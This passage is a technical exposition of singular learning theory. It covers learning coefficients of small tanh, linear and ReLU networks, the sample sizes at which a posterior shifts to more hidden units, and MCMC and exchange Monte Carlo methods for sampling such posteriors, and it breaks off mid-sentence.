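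With one input and one output, each group has a single term, and terms are counted until their sizes add up to the number of spare units. If the teacher is zero, a network with two units has 2 spare units. The first term has size 1, and the remaining 1 covers a third of the next term, which has size 3. So 2λ = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 and λ = 2/3, as before. With four units, the first two terms add up to exactly 4, so 2λ = 2 and λ = 1.

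The rule can be understood in terms of volume. Let ε = √t, so that the low-loss volume is proportional to ε^(2λ), and suppose the B spare incoming weights all have size about ρ. This restriction multiplies the volume by ρ^B. A sum of degree m, such as g₁ or g₂, then has size about ρ^m. If that is larger than ε, the outgoing weights have to cancel it, which multiplies the volume by a further ε/ρ^m. A smaller ρ therefore reduces the factor ρ^B but leaves fewer sums to cancel.

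Writing ρ = ε^z, the power of ε in the volume is

Bz + Σ max(0, 1 − mz),

with one term in the sum for each item. The volume is largest where this power is smallest. By the duality theorem of linear programming, that smallest value is exactly the number of items the budget B can buy. In the two-unit example the expression is 2z + max(0, 1 − z) + max(0, 1 − 3z), and its minimum, at z = 1/3, is 4/3.

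This argument counts only some of the low-loss weights. Others may add enough volume to lower λ, so in general the rule gives an upper bound on λ. Kurumadani's proof has the same limitation because it follows only one branch of the blow-ups, on which the spare outgoing weights can be replaced by the sums they produce. The bound is exact if that replacement is possible for every nonzero choice of the spare incoming weights.

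The rule requires an activation function that is analytic and zero at zero. If the activation is a polynomial, as in the quadratic networks for which closed forms exist, there are only finitely many shelves, and Kurumadani treats only teachers without hidden units.

### Zeroed and duplicated units

When the teacher has units of its own, a spare unit can either be zeroed or duplicate one of them. Take a student with two units and the teacher α tanh(βx). If the second unit's weights are both near zero, the loss behaves like

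K ≈ A² + B² + (a₂b₂)²,

where A and B are the errors in the first unit's outgoing and incoming weights, apart from constant factors. Each of the three terms contributes ½, and λ = 3/2.

Now suppose that both incoming weights are near β, at β + p₁ and β + p₂. Expanding around βx gives

f(x) − f*(x) ≈ (a₁ + a₂ − α) tanh(βx) + (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂) x·tanh′(βx) + ½(a₁p₁² + a₂p₂²) x²·tanh″(βx).

The first two coefficients must vanish, which requires one condition on the outgoing weights and one on the incoming weights. When they do and a₂ is small, the third is close to ½a₂p₂². The loss then behaves like two squares plus a₂²p₂⁴. Each square contributes ½ to λ. The last term contributes ¼, the smaller of the ratios for a₂ (½) and p₂ (¼), so λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4. Adjusting the first unit's weights can cancel the first-order effect of moving the second unit, which leaves only the weaker second-order effect.

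In the shopping problem, this removes the item that costs 1. With one input and one output, the prices for duplicated units are therefore 2, 3, 4 and so on, and r is still 2H*. A single spare unit has a budget of 1 and buys half an item. The better of the two arrangements gives the following values of λ:

| Student width | 0-unit teacher | 1-unit teacher | 2-unit teacher | 3-unit teacher | 4-unit teacher |
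|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/4 | 2 | | |
| 3 | 5/6 | 3/2 | 9/4 | 3 | |
| 4 | 1 | 5/3 | 5/2 | 13/4 | 4 |

These values are exact for one-input tanh networks, because Kurumadani's better bound agrees with Aoyagi's earlier exact results. They apply when the student can match its teacher exactly, so the entry for a one-unit teacher may not apply to a one-unit solution that only approximates a two-unit teacher.

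Kurumadani illustrates the proof by working through one entry in full, with four tanh units, a one-unit teacher and three spare units set to zero. The branches of the blow-up give ratios from 11/6 to 5/2, and the smallest is the bound. The rule gives the same result, since r = 2 and a total weight of 3 covers one item of weight 1 and two thirds of the next. Duplicating the teacher's unit three times instead gives a smaller value. The total weight of 3 then covers one item of weight 2 and a third of the next, so λ = 5/3, as in the table.

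A student could also zero some spare units and use others as duplicates. Aoyagi proves that λ at any optimal setting is a sum over clusters of units that share the same incoming weights up to sign. Within a cluster, each further spare unit adds no more to λ than the one before, so splitting the spare units between clusters never gives a lower λ than putting them all in the best single cluster. The lowest λ therefore comes from either zeroing all the spare units or making them all duplicates in one cluster.

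Which treatment gives the lower λ depends on the number of spare units. The next table lists how much the spare units add to λ, beyond the teacher's own H*, for networks with one input and one output.

| Spare units | All zeroed | All duplicates of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 9 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 10 | 11/7 | 8/5 |
| 16 | 2 | 13/6 |

Duplicating spare units gives a lower λ than zeroing them when there are up to eight. The two tie at nine, and zeroing gives the lower λ from ten on. Zeroed units do worse at first because they always have a constraint of degree 1, which adds to λ. But the tanh series has no even powers, so the degrees of their later constraints rise by 2 each time, while those for duplicates rise by 1. With many spare units, these higher degrees keep λ lower for zeroed units.

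With M outputs, where M is at least two, moving the original unit can cancel a duplicate's first-order effect on only one of them. This leaves M − 1 effects to count at first order and M at each later order. Applying the rule to both arrangements, duplication gives a λ no higher than zeroing does for up to 8 spare units with two outputs, and for up to M + 3 with three or more. These limits depend on the activation function. For swish, a smooth relative of ReLU whose series contains the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, Kurumadani finds a limit of 17 spare units for up to three outputs and 3M + 8 for more. For eˣ − 1, whose series contains every power, duplication never gives a higher λ than zeroing.

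Duplicates may not make up most of a small student's posterior, even though they have a lower λ than zeroed settings. In the two-unit student with a one-unit teacher, zeroed settings have λ = 3/2, with multiplicity 2 where both spare weights are zero. The ratio of posterior mass near duplicates to mass near zeroed units is therefore n^(1/4)/log n, up to a constant, and it grows only about threefold between n = 100 and n = 1,000,000. The constant depends on the prior and the teacher, and can easily have a larger effect than this growth.

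The rule does not cover biases as it stands, because a bias acts like the weight on a second input fixed at 1. With x₂ = 1, the monomials x₁ and x₁x₂² are the same function, but the rule counts them separately. In the smallest case, λ still follows from the same kind of expansion. In the two-unit student with seven weights from the previous section, the second unit can nearly duplicate the first, with errors p in its incoming weight and q in its bias. Matching the teacher to first order then takes four conditions and leaves a second-order term proportional to a₂(px + q)². The loss behaves like four squares plus a₂²(p² + q²)², so λ = 2 + ½ = 5/2.

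Zeroing the spare unit instead imposes five independent conditions and also gives λ = 5/2. With biases and a constant, λ is therefore 5/2 at every optimal setting for a one-unit teacher, compared with 7/2 for a two-unit teacher. The multiplicity doesn't distinguish the two arrangements either. It reaches 2 at zeroed settings where both a₂ and b₂ are zero, and at duplicates where a₂ is zero.

### Where the bound is not tight

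With several inputs, each unit's incoming weights form a vector, and some directions of that vector are more favourable than the rule assumes, so the rule's upper bound on the learning coefficient λ can be too high. For example, a student with two tanh units, two inputs and two outputs has four incoming weights, and the Taylor expansion of its output has four coefficients of degree 1 in those weights. When the teacher is zero, the rule therefore gives λ ≤ 2. Aoyagi's exact formulas, which cover zero teachers and students with up to four units, give λ = 5/3.

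The missing volume is at settings where the two incoming vectors are almost parallel. For a general pair of vectors, each output imposes two linear conditions on its two outgoing weights, so both weights must be near zero. If the vectors are parallel, both units respond to the same combination of the inputs, so each output imposes only one linear condition. Making the vectors parallel reduces the volume, but removing two conditions increases it by more. Kurumadani's argument leaves out these parallel directions, along which the outgoing weights can no longer be replaced by the sums they produce.

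The gap between the bound and the exact value is wider for linear units, where σ(x) = x, so the network multiplies its input by two matrices. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, and Aoyagi and Watanabe also found its learning coefficients in 2005. For d inputs, d outputs, d units and a zero teacher, Kurumadani's bound is d²/2 for d ≥ 2, while the exact value is 3d²/8 if d is even and (3d² + 1)/8 if d is odd. With d = 2, the bound is 2 and the exact value is 3/2. The tanh network of the same size has a slightly larger coefficient, 5/3, because the cubic terms of tanh impose conditions that the linear network lacks.

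Exact calculation is still difficult beyond such families. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds λ for any two-variable polynomial with rational coefficients, but even a two-unit student without biases has four weights.

A lower bound on λ is easier to get. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that 2λ at a local minimum of an analytic loss is at least the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each direction in which the loss curves to second order contributes ½ to λ, and flatter directions can only add to this. For the two-unit tanh student with no biases, trained on a one-unit teacher, the rank at the end of the line of duplicates is 2, so λ ≥ 1. The remaining ¼ comes from the fourth-order direction, which doesn't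 add to the Hessian's rank because the second derivative along it is zero.

### ReLU and the loss that is not analytic

An analytic function equals its own power series near every point. All the calculations so far rely on this, because they expand the loss in powers of the weights. With ReLU, the output has a corner at each unit's activation boundary. Averaging over inputs smooths the loss, but not completely. Suppose that the teacher is ReLU(x), the student is ReLU(x − c), and inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. The mean squared error is

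c²/2 − c³/3 if c is positive, and c²/2 − c³/6 if c is negative.

The two formulas agree up to the second derivative at c = 0, but the third derivative jumps from −1 to −2, so no single power series describes both sides. In this example λ is still ½, because the c² term determines how fast the volume shrinks. Learning coefficients defined by volume can therefore exist for ReLU networks, but calculating them without Hironaka's theorem requires other methods.

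Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, avoid the problem by finding one large set of good weights. In this set, the weights that reproduce the teacher are within about 1/√n of the teacher's values. The spare units have negative incoming weights and biases that keep them dead, and all their weights can vary over a range that doesn't shrink as n grows. The excess loss on this set is at most a constant divided by n. The volume shrinks by a factor of 1/√n for each weight that has to match, and the spare weights cost nothing. The average free energy therefore satisfies

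E[Fₙ] ≤ nL + λ log n + C,

where L is the lowest possible loss, C is a constant, and λ is half the number of weights in the teacher. The teacher can be the smallest network that computes the function. The result holds for inputs that are bounded or never negative, and also for students with more layers than the teacher.

A teacher with one input, one output, H* hidden units, biases and a constant has 3H* + 1 weights. The coefficient in the bound is half that number, which is 2 for a one-unit teacher and 7/2 for a two-unit teacher. It doesn't depend on the student's width, whereas λ for the tanh networks above grows slowly with width. If inputs can take any real value, however, the coefficient in the bound rises by ½ for each spare unit. A spare unit with a nonzero incoming weight is then active on some inputs, so its outgoing weight has to be close to zero.

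The bound is loose even when the student and teacher each have one unit, because it counts every weight and so includes the one free direction that rescaling gives each unit. If the teacher's boundaries are distinct and within the input range, excluding these directions lowers the coefficient from (3H* + 1)/2 to (2H* + 1)/2, or from 2 to 3/2 for one unit.

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for the learning coefficients of two-layer ReLU networks with biases but no output constant. The formula takes rescaling into account. It divides the inputs into regions throughout which each unit is either active or inactive. Within a region, the network is linear, so the coefficients for linear networks apply. The formula removes dead units, divides the others into groups, and adds up the groups' coefficients.

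The smallest case has one input, one output and a single working unit. Where it is active, the unit computes a(bx + c), so its three weights must meet two conditions: the products ab and ac must match the teacher's values. The formula gives λ = 1, whereas counting all three weights would give 3/2. If the student also has a dead unit, the formula excludes it and λ stays at 1. When the teacher is zero and the student's only unit is dead, λ is 0 because a region of positive prior volume fits perfectly.

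When two ReLU units duplicate the teacher's unit, the local coefficient is 4/3. The formula again gives λ = 1, because the duplicates belong to the same group, but its derivation treats the regions as fixed, although they move with the weights. Suppose the two activation boundaries are a small distance δ apart, and the student matches the teacher on both sides of them. Between the boundaries, the student and teacher differ by an amount proportional to δ over an interval of length proportional to δ, so the mean squared error is proportional to δ³. Keeping the error below t requires δ to be below about t^(1/3), which adds 1/3 to the volume exponent. The corresponding tanh term is proportional to the fourth power of the separation and adds 1/4.

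For bounded inputs, this leaves the smallest λ at 1, because a spare unit can be dead instead. But it changes which kind of spare unit gives the lowest λ, from duplicates in small tanh students without biases to dead units in ReLU students with biases.

Muta and Imaizumi also tested their Hessian bound on three-input networks with a zero teacher, using either ReLU or GELU, a similar but analytic activation function. For each network, they chose five optimal weight settings in which every unit of the last hidden layer had either zero incoming or zero outgoing weights. They estimated λ by sampling weights near each setting and compared 2λ with the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. For GELU, 2λ was roughly an upper limit on that number, consistent with the theorem. For ReLU, the results did not clearly support the bound. This may be because the theorem assumes an analytic loss, but errors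 in the sampled estimates could also be responsible.

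## The sample size at which an extra hidden unit is worth its cost

A second hidden unit lowers the loss and raises the learning coefficient. At the critical sample size, the two effects balance, and the one-unit and two-unit phases have equal posterior mass.

### Equating two free energies

Leave out the log log n terms and write the free energies of the two phases as

F₁ ≈ nL₁ + λ₁ log n + c₁ and F₂ ≈ nL₂ + λ₂ log n + c₂.

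Setting them equal gives

nΔL = Δλ log n + Δc,

where ΔL = L₁ − L₂ is the loss gap, Δλ = λ₂ − λ₁ is the cost of the extra unit and Δc = c₂ − c₁.

If Δc is zero, the condition becomes n/log n = Δλ/ΔL. Chen and colleagues point out that n/log n increases once n is above 3, so there is only one solution in the range that matters. If the more accurate phase also had the lower λ and the lower constant, it would have more posterior mass at every n, so there would be no switch.

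A student with two tanh units, one input and no biases has a learning coefficient of 5/4 for a one-unit teacher and 2 for a two-unit teacher, as calculated in the previous section, so Δλ = 3/4. With a loss gap of 0.005, n/log n has to reach 150, which happens near n = 1,040, where both sides of the equation equal about 5.2. With a gap of 0.0005, n has to reach about 14,400. A gap ten times smaller therefore requires about fourteen times as much data, because the penalty, Δλ log n, also grows with n.

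These gaps are realistic for small networks. Suppose that the teacher is

f*(x) = tanh(0.5x) + tanh(1.5x)

and that the inputs have a standard normal distribution. The best single unit is roughly 1.78 tanh(1.05x), and its mean squared error is only about 0.0007. To get the loss gap, divide this error by 2s², where s² is the noise variance. A noise variance of 0.07 gives a gap of 0.005, and a noise variance of 0.7 gives 0.0005. The two critical sample sizes above therefore belong to the same teacher at two noise levels. Noise changes ΔL but not Δλ.

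Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, proved a related bound for teachers that the student cannot reproduce exactly. Apart from a term due to the noise, the average free energy of a student with K hidden units is at most the minimum, over k from 0 to K, of

(n/s²)·E(k) + λ(k) log n,

plus a constant. Here E(k) measures the squared error that remains with k working units. For one input, one output and biases, λ(k) adds 3/2 for each working unit and ½ for each spare one, so putting a spare unit to work costs 1. The value of k that minimises the expression increases with n. The theorem is only an upper bound, however, and does not prove that the posterior itself moves through these stages.

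In wider students, the same equation determines whether an intermediate phase ever holds the largest share of the posterior. A student with three tanh units has λ = 3/2, 9/4 and 3 for teachers with one, two and three units, so the second and third units each add 3/4 to λ. Chen and colleagues show that successive transitions happen in order only if Δλ/ΔL increases from one to the next. If the constants are also equal, the second unit must therefore lower the loss by more than the third does. Otherwise the posterior goes directly from one unit to three.

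### Constants and chance

The constant Δc has a large effect at these sample sizes. The table gives the critical sample size for Δλ = 3/4.

| Loss gap | Δc = −2 | Δc = 0 | Δc = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 545 | 1,040 | 1,500 |
| 0.0005 | 9,800 | 14,400 | 18,800 |

A constant of this size can easily arise. A function that needs both tanh units has eight equivalent weight settings, so a calculation around just one of them overstates the free energy of the two-unit phase by log 8, or about 2.1.

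Chen and colleagues estimate Δc from the prior density at the centre of each phase. With a standard normal prior, this contributes half the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, the sum favours the one-unit phase by only about 0.4, which moves the first answer from 1,040 to about 1,130. The effect is larger in their own network, a small ReLU autoencoder whose weight vectors form regular polygons at its solutions. Going from five corners to six raises λ by 3/2 and lowers the loss by 0.02055. Without the prior, the predicted switch is near n = 445. The prior adds 2.75 to Δc and moves the prediction to 601, close to where the switch appears in posterior samples. For another transition in the same network, the prior moves the prediction from 327 to 380.

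Even when all the constants are known, the change is gradual. For a gap of 0.005 and Δc = 0, the odds favour the one-unit phase by ten to one at n = 460 and are ten to one against it at about n = 1,560.

The sample size at which the odds are equal also varies between datasets, because the equation uses the expected loss while the posterior depends on the observed log-likelihoods. With Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood advantage of the true function over the best one-unit function has mean nΔL and a standard deviation of about √(2nΔL). At n = 1,040, the mean is 5.2 and the standard deviation is 3.2. A dataset whose advantage is one standard deviation above the mean reaches equal odds near n = 490, and one whose advantage is one standard deviation below reaches them near n = 2,050. An experiment therefore has to average over many datasets to test the predicted value precisely.

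### The error that one unit leaves

A more basic weakness of the calculation so far is that λ₁ = 5/4 comes from a teacher that one unit can reproduce exactly, but a switch to two units occurs only if one unit is not enough. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, defines the learning coefficient by how far the loss exceeds its minimum, whether or not the model contains the true distribution. The definition therefore still applies to the best one-unit solution, but the coefficient may no longer be 5/4.

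A second-order expansion shows what changes. Let the teacher be α₁ tanh(β₁x) + α₂ tanh(β₂x), where β₁ and β₂ are close together and α = α₁ + α₂ is not zero. Expand both units around the weighted average β = (α₁β₁ + α₂β₂)/α. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

f*(x) ≈ α tanh(βx) + (T/2α)·x² tanh″(βx), with T = α₁α₂(β₁ − β₂)².

The student's function has the same form, with a₁a₂(b₁ − b₂)² in place of T. Once the student's total outgoing weight and average incoming weight are at their best values, its excess loss over the teacher is approximately

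K ≈ C·[a₁a₂(b₁ − b₂)² − T]²,

where C is a positive number that depends on the inputs, the noise, α and β. Moving the total or the average away from its best value adds two ordinary squares.

If the two student units are duplicates, b₁ = b₂ and K = CT². This value of K is the loss gap ΔL, which is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the distance between the teacher's incoming weights. Halving that distance lowers a gap of 0.005 to about 0.0003 and raises the calculated critical sample size from 1,040 to about 24,000. The expansion is rough for units as far apart as those in the example, where it gives a mean squared error of 0.0010 for the best single unit, compared with the true 0.0007.

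Multiplying out the bracket gives

K ≈ ΔL − 2CT·a₁a₂(b₁ − b₂)² + C·a₁²a₂²(b₁ − b₂)⁴.

For a one-unit teacher, T is zero and only the last term remains, which is the fourth-order term that gave λ = 5/4. For a two-unit teacher, the error that one unit leaves adds the middle term, which is quadratic in the separation b₁ − b₂. Separating the duplicates lowers the loss if T and a₁a₂ have the same sign and raises it if they have opposite signs.

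In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved the general version, which does not require the teacher's units to be close together. They assume the loss of the best smaller network curves upwards in every direction, and they collect the second-order effects of separating the duplicates in a matrix. If the matrix is positive definite, points where the duplicates' outgoing weights have the same sign are local minima, and points where the signs are opposite are saddle points. If it is negative definite, the reverse holds. Points where one of the outgoing weights is zero are always saddle points.

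The error also has no minimum where a spare unit's outgoing weight is zero. If the incoming weight is nonzero, a small change to the outgoing weight in the right direction usually reduces the error. If the incoming weight is also zero, the gradient is zero, but Fukumizu and Amari prove that the point is a saddle point.

Fukumizu and Amari also checked a case numerically, with one input, two hidden units and no biases. The activation φ was the logistic function, and the target was 2φ(x) − φ(4x) plus a little noise. The best single unit was 0.984 φ(0.475x). In this case the matrix is a single number, 1.910. Because it is positive, duplicates with outgoing weights of the same sign should be minima. They split the outgoing weight equally and evaluated the loss at a million random points nearby, and it was higher at all of them.

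### When there is no sharp switch

The middle term matters at the sample sizes where the switch should occur. If the last term were the only one, a₁a₂(b₁ − b₂)² could grow to about 1/√(Cn) before n times that term reached 1. At that separation, n times the middle term has size 2√(nΔL). At the calculated critical sample size, nΔL is 5.2, so this size is about 4.6 and the middle term dominates. So when the teacher's units are close together, a sample large enough to tell the two functions apart is also large enough to reveal the residual curvature. When the units are farther apart, the middle term can be weaker, because separating the duplicates may do little to correct the error that one unit leaves.

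Where the duplicates are local minima, the residual curvature makes the fourth-order direction quadratic. The loss then has three quadratic directions and one flat direction, so λ₁ is 3/2 and Δλ is ½. With Δc = 0, the critical sample size falls from 1,040 to about 650 for a gap of 0.005, and from 14,400 to about 9,100 for a gap of 0.0005. The constant also changes, because weak curvature leaves more volume than strong curvature.

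In this case, it is reasonable to describe the change as a switch between two separate phases if the two-unit solutions are far away in weight space. But the minima are not surrounded by higher loss, because shifting outgoing weight from one duplicate to the other moves the student along the line at constant loss to the saddle points, and from there the loss falls. The one-unit phase has to exclude the part of the line with the saddle points, or its lowest-loss point will again be on its boundary.

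Duplicates that are saddle points do not form a phase separate from the two-unit solution. For the example teacher, tanh(0.5x) + tanh(1.5x), T is positive, so the saddle points are the duplicates whose outgoing weights have the same sign. If the student starts with two duplicates that share the outgoing weight equally, moving their incoming weights apart lowers the loss all the way to the two-unit solution. As a function of b₁ − b₂, the loss has two minima with a hump between them, as in the second-order transition described in the first section. With few data the posterior covers the hump and both minima, and as data are added it gradually concentrates around the minima. Duplicates whose outgoing weights have opposite signs do form a separate one-unit region, because they are local minima for this teacher. A standard normal prior gives them less than half the density of an equal split, but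 they can still hold some of the posterior. The figures of 1,040 and 14,400 for this teacher are therefore only rough estimates of how much data the change requires.

For teacher units that are close together, the complexity penalty itself rises in stages:

- While nΔL is well below 1, the data cannot distinguish T from zero, and the penalty grows like (5/4) log n.
- Once nΔL is well above 1, the data determine the total outgoing weight, the average incoming weight and a₁a₂(b₁ − b₂)². These are three conditions on four weights, so the penalty grows like (3/2) log n.
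- The fourth condition comes from third-order terms, whose effect on the loss is proportional to the sixth power of β₁ − β₂. Only when n is large enough to detect them does the growth reach 2 log n.

Halving the distance between the teacher's units multiplies the sample size needed for the second stage by 16 and for the third by 64. Between those two sample sizes, the posterior concentrates around a curve of two-unit solutions rather than isolated points.

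With biases, every point on the line of duplicates can be a saddle point, even with one input. Minima on such lines were rare in the networks that Martinelli and colleagues studied. A sharp switch is therefore less plausible in the usual student with biases than in the simplified student whose learning coefficients are easiest to calculate.

### Teachers that approach a smaller network

The expansion suggests that nΔL decides whether a student behaves as if its teacher were simpler. Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, study what happens when this quantity stays fixed as n grows. Their student has one hidden unit, with outgoing weight a and N incoming weights b, and the noise variance is 1. The teacher is

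a₀ f(b₀, x)/√n,

so it gets weaker as the sample grows. The simpler model in this case has no hidden units and always outputs zero. The loss gap between that model and the teacher is c/n, where c is a constant, so nΔL always equals c.

To get numerical results, Watanabe and Amari replace the nonlinear unit with a linear one that outputs the sum of a·bⱼ·eⱼ(x), where the N functions eⱼ are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. The output depends only on the products wⱼ = abⱼ, so the student computes the same functions as a linear regression with N coefficients and differs only in its prior. A smooth prior on a and b gives w a prior density proportional to ‖w‖^(−(N−1)) near zero, which pulls the estimates towards zero.

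The measure of performance is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the Bayesian prediction. The ordinary regression with a smooth prior on w has an error of N/(2n). Watanabe and Amari write the student's error as λ/(2n), so their λ is twice the usual learning coefficient and equals N for the regression. When the teacher is exactly zero, the student's λ is 1. They calculated the student's λ for N from 2 to 6 as a function of R = |a₀|·‖b₀‖, where R²/2 = nΔL and ΔL is the loss gap.

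| Incoming weights N | Error relative to regression, zero teacher | R at which the student does worse | Corresponding nΔL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | above 2.8 | above 3.9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3.8 to 6.8 | 7.2 to 23 |
| 4 to 6 | 1/4 to 1/6 | never | never |

A pull towards zero helps if the teacher is nearly zero, but it can hurt at intermediate distances when there are few incoming weights. Far from zero, λ is approximately N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/R². At R = 5 this puts the error 2% above the regression's for N = 2 and 10% below it for N = 6. The change from singular to regular behaviour is continuous in nΔL. A tanh unit with one input and a bias is close to the N = 2 case when its incoming weights are small, because its output is then almost a linear combination of x and a constant.

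At the exact singularity, where the teacher is zero, Watanabe and Amari's λ is 1 for every prior that satisfies their conditions, but when the teacher is only close to zero, their general formula contains the prior density along the line a = 0. For their curves, they assume that this density depends only on the length of b, in which case it cancels. *Effect of Prior Distribution* (Maki and Watanabe, 2022) studies how the prior affects the generalisation error when the data come from a distribution near a singularity.

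Watanabe and Amari conclude that, for any c, model selection by free energy (also called selection by evidence) chooses the zero model with probability one when n is large enough. This happens even where the one-unit model predicts better. The zero model's poorer fit adds c to its free energy however large n is, while the one-unit model's penalty grows like ½ log n. With N = 2 and R = 2.8, the one-unit model's error is 1/n and the zero model's is 3.9/n, yet the zero model has the lower free energy once ½ log n exceeds 3.9, which, ignoring constants, happens at n of about 2,500. For larger c, the required n can be far beyond any practical sample, because it grows like e^(2c).

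With a fixed teacher, the phase that holds most of the posterior can also differ from the phase that predicts best, but only over a limited range of n. Prediction error is the increase in average free energy from one more data point, so a penalty of λ log n in the free energy becomes λ/n in the error. The two-unit phase on its own therefore predicts better than the one-unit phase once nΔL exceeds Δλ, rather than Δλ log n. With the original values, ΔL = 0.005 and Δλ = 3/4, this happens at n = 150. From there until about n = 1,040, most of the posterior is still in the one-unit phase, although the two-unit phase would predict better.

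## How a posterior is sampled and its hidden units are counted

The critical sample sizes in the previous section are predictions about posterior mass, and testing them requires samples from the posterior. These samples usually come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through weight space by random steps. The rules for these steps ensure that an infinitely long chain spends time in each phase in proportion to the phase's posterior mass, but a chain of practical length may cross between phases only a few times, or never.

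### Metropolis and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The Metropolis algorithm proposes a small random change to the weights. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior density and accepts any other change with probability equal to the new density divided by the old. *Neural Networks and WAIC*, a web page with code that reproduces a figure from Watanabe's textbook, applies the algorithm to students with one to five logistic hidden units. The teacher has three units and n is 200. The code runs one chain for each width on each of 20 data sets. The chain takes 20,000 steps to settle, while the code adjusts the step size until the chain accepts 20–40% of proposals. The chain then takes 50,000 more steps, and the code keeps every tenth.

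A chain can get stuck when the weights between two phases fit the data badly. Suppose the excess loss reaches 0.01 on the best route between the phases. With 1,000 data points, the posterior density at the top of this barrier is lower by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. With 2,000 points, the factor is almost 500 million. A chain can also get stuck because the route is narrow. A spare unit's weights can vary over a large range, and only a small part of that range leads to a two-unit solution. The step size adds to the problem, because steps that suit the wide one-unit phase are often too long for the narrower two-unit phase.

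Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle rolling over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior density. Each step starts with a random push and follows the gradient for some distance, so the particle travels further than in a Metropolis step. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) sets this distance by stopping when the path starts to turn back. But the particle can climb only as high as its kinetic energy allows. With seven weights and standard settings, the kinetic energy averages 3.5 and exceeds 10 in about one push out of 180, and much of that energy may go into motion in the wrong direction.

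Murfet and colleagues used NUTS to sample the last two layers of a larger network. These layers had only 18 weights, and the group expected NUTS to work well. In theory, sampling both layers should give better predictions than sampling the last layer alone. In one of their four network designs, sampling both layers gave clearly worse predictions, with an error that fell like 9.7/n, compared with 6.4/n for the last layer alone. They suggest that NUTS may have sampled the singular posterior of the two layers poorly.

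A chain that gets stuck in one phase can hide a transition or create a false one. The two-unit phase seems to become dominant too late, or never, if every chain starts in the one-unit phase, and too early if every chain starts at the teacher's weights. If a sampler moves freely between the phases at n = 500 but not at n = 5,000, the results can show a sudden change between those sample sizes that depends only on where the chains started.

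### Exchange Monte Carlo

Exchange Monte Carlo, also called replica exchange or parallel tempering, runs several chains at once. Each chain samples a flattened posterior with density proportional to

φ(w)·exp(−βnLₙ(w)),

where the inverse temperature β runs from 0, which gives the prior, to 1, which gives the posterior. Chains at small β cross barriers easily. Every so often, neighbouring chains propose to swap their weights, and they accept with probability

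min(1, exp[(β′ − β)·n·(Lₙ(w′) − Lₙ(w))]),

where w′ is the current setting of the chain with the larger value, β′. Weights that a chain found at small β can thus reach β = 1 without crossing a barrier there.

Nagata and Watanabe (2008), in *Exchange Monte Carlo Sampling From Bayesian Posterior for Singular Learning Machines*, proposed that exchange Monte Carlo helps singular models more than regular ones, and supported this by comparing numerically calculated free energies with theoretical ones. The volume law gives a possible reason. When a chain is near the best weights, its excess nLₙ approximately follows a gamma distribution with shape λ and scale 1/β, so the swap rate between two chains depends only on λ and the ratio of their β values. A 100-unit tanh student with a zero teacher has λ = 5, which gives a swap rate of 29% at a ratio of 2. A regular model with the same number of weights,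 200, has λ = 100 and a swap rate of about one in a million at that ratio. It therefore needs many more chains to cover the same range of β.

A first-order transition can still block the swaps. The product βn acts roughly like a sample size, so if n is above its critical value, the chains at small β are in the one-unit phase and those at large β are in the two-unit phase. The two phases differ in nLₙ by about nΔL, which is about 25 for n = 5,000 and a loss gap ΔL of 0.005. The changeover happens near β = 0.2, and neighboring chains there must have close values of β or they will hardly ever swap.

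Choosing the number of chains, their β values and their step sizes takes trial and error. *Sequential Exchange Monte Carlo* (Nabika, Nagata and colleagues, 2025) automates these choices. The method starts with many draws from the prior and adds one value of β at a time. It uses the samples at the current value to estimate the swap rate for any candidate next value, and picks the candidate that keeps the rate constant. The new chain then alternates Metropolis steps with swaps against randomly chosen stored samples. The method extrapolates the step size from earlier values of β and corrects it until the chain accepts about half its proposals.

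Nabika and colleagues tested their method on a problem with two weights that resembles two phases close to a transition. Its two narrow peaks hold about 87% and 13% of the probability. Between them the density falls by a factor of about e^1,875, so an ordinary Metropolis chain with small steps would never find the second peak. Another test fits a curve with a sum of 3 or 10 Gaussian bumps, each with its own height, position and width. This sum is a two-layer network with an unusual activation function. They found their method as efficient as exchange Monte Carlo with hand-tuned settings.

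It was also as efficient as a tuned version of sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples from the prior to the posterior in stages, copying samples that fit well and dropping others at each stage. *Convergence Bounds for Sequential Monte Carlo on Multimodal Distributions using Soft Decomposition* (Lee and Santana-Gijzen, 2024) proves error bounds for this approach that depend on how fast chains mix within each peak, not on how fast they cross between peaks. But the population has to be large enough. Nabika and colleagues warn that if the algorithm copies only a few samples at each stage, one of two distant peaks can end up with too small a share.

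### Counting units in a sample

No posterior sample is exactly degenerate, so counting its hidden units requires a tolerance. The size of individual weights is a poor basis for this tolerance, because rescaling a ReLU unit can make its weights larger or smaller without changing its function. For example, the unit 0.001·ReLU(5x) has a large incoming weight but a slope of only 0.005. Multiplying incoming by outgoing weights solves this problem, because rescaling doesn't change the products. For a ReLU unit with outgoing weight a, incoming weight b and bias c, the products ab and ac and the sign of b determine the unit's function.

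Products are also more informative than norms for tanh units with small incoming weights. In Kurumadani's four-unit example, the spare units affect the output only through sums of terms such as ab and ab³. But a product can be large for a unit that does nothing, such as a dead ReLU unit or a tanh unit with a bias so large that its output is constant. The standard deviation of a unit's contribution, aσ(bx + c), over the inputs is near zero for any unit that is effectively constant, so it works in all these cases.

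For a tanh student, a count can then proceed as follows:

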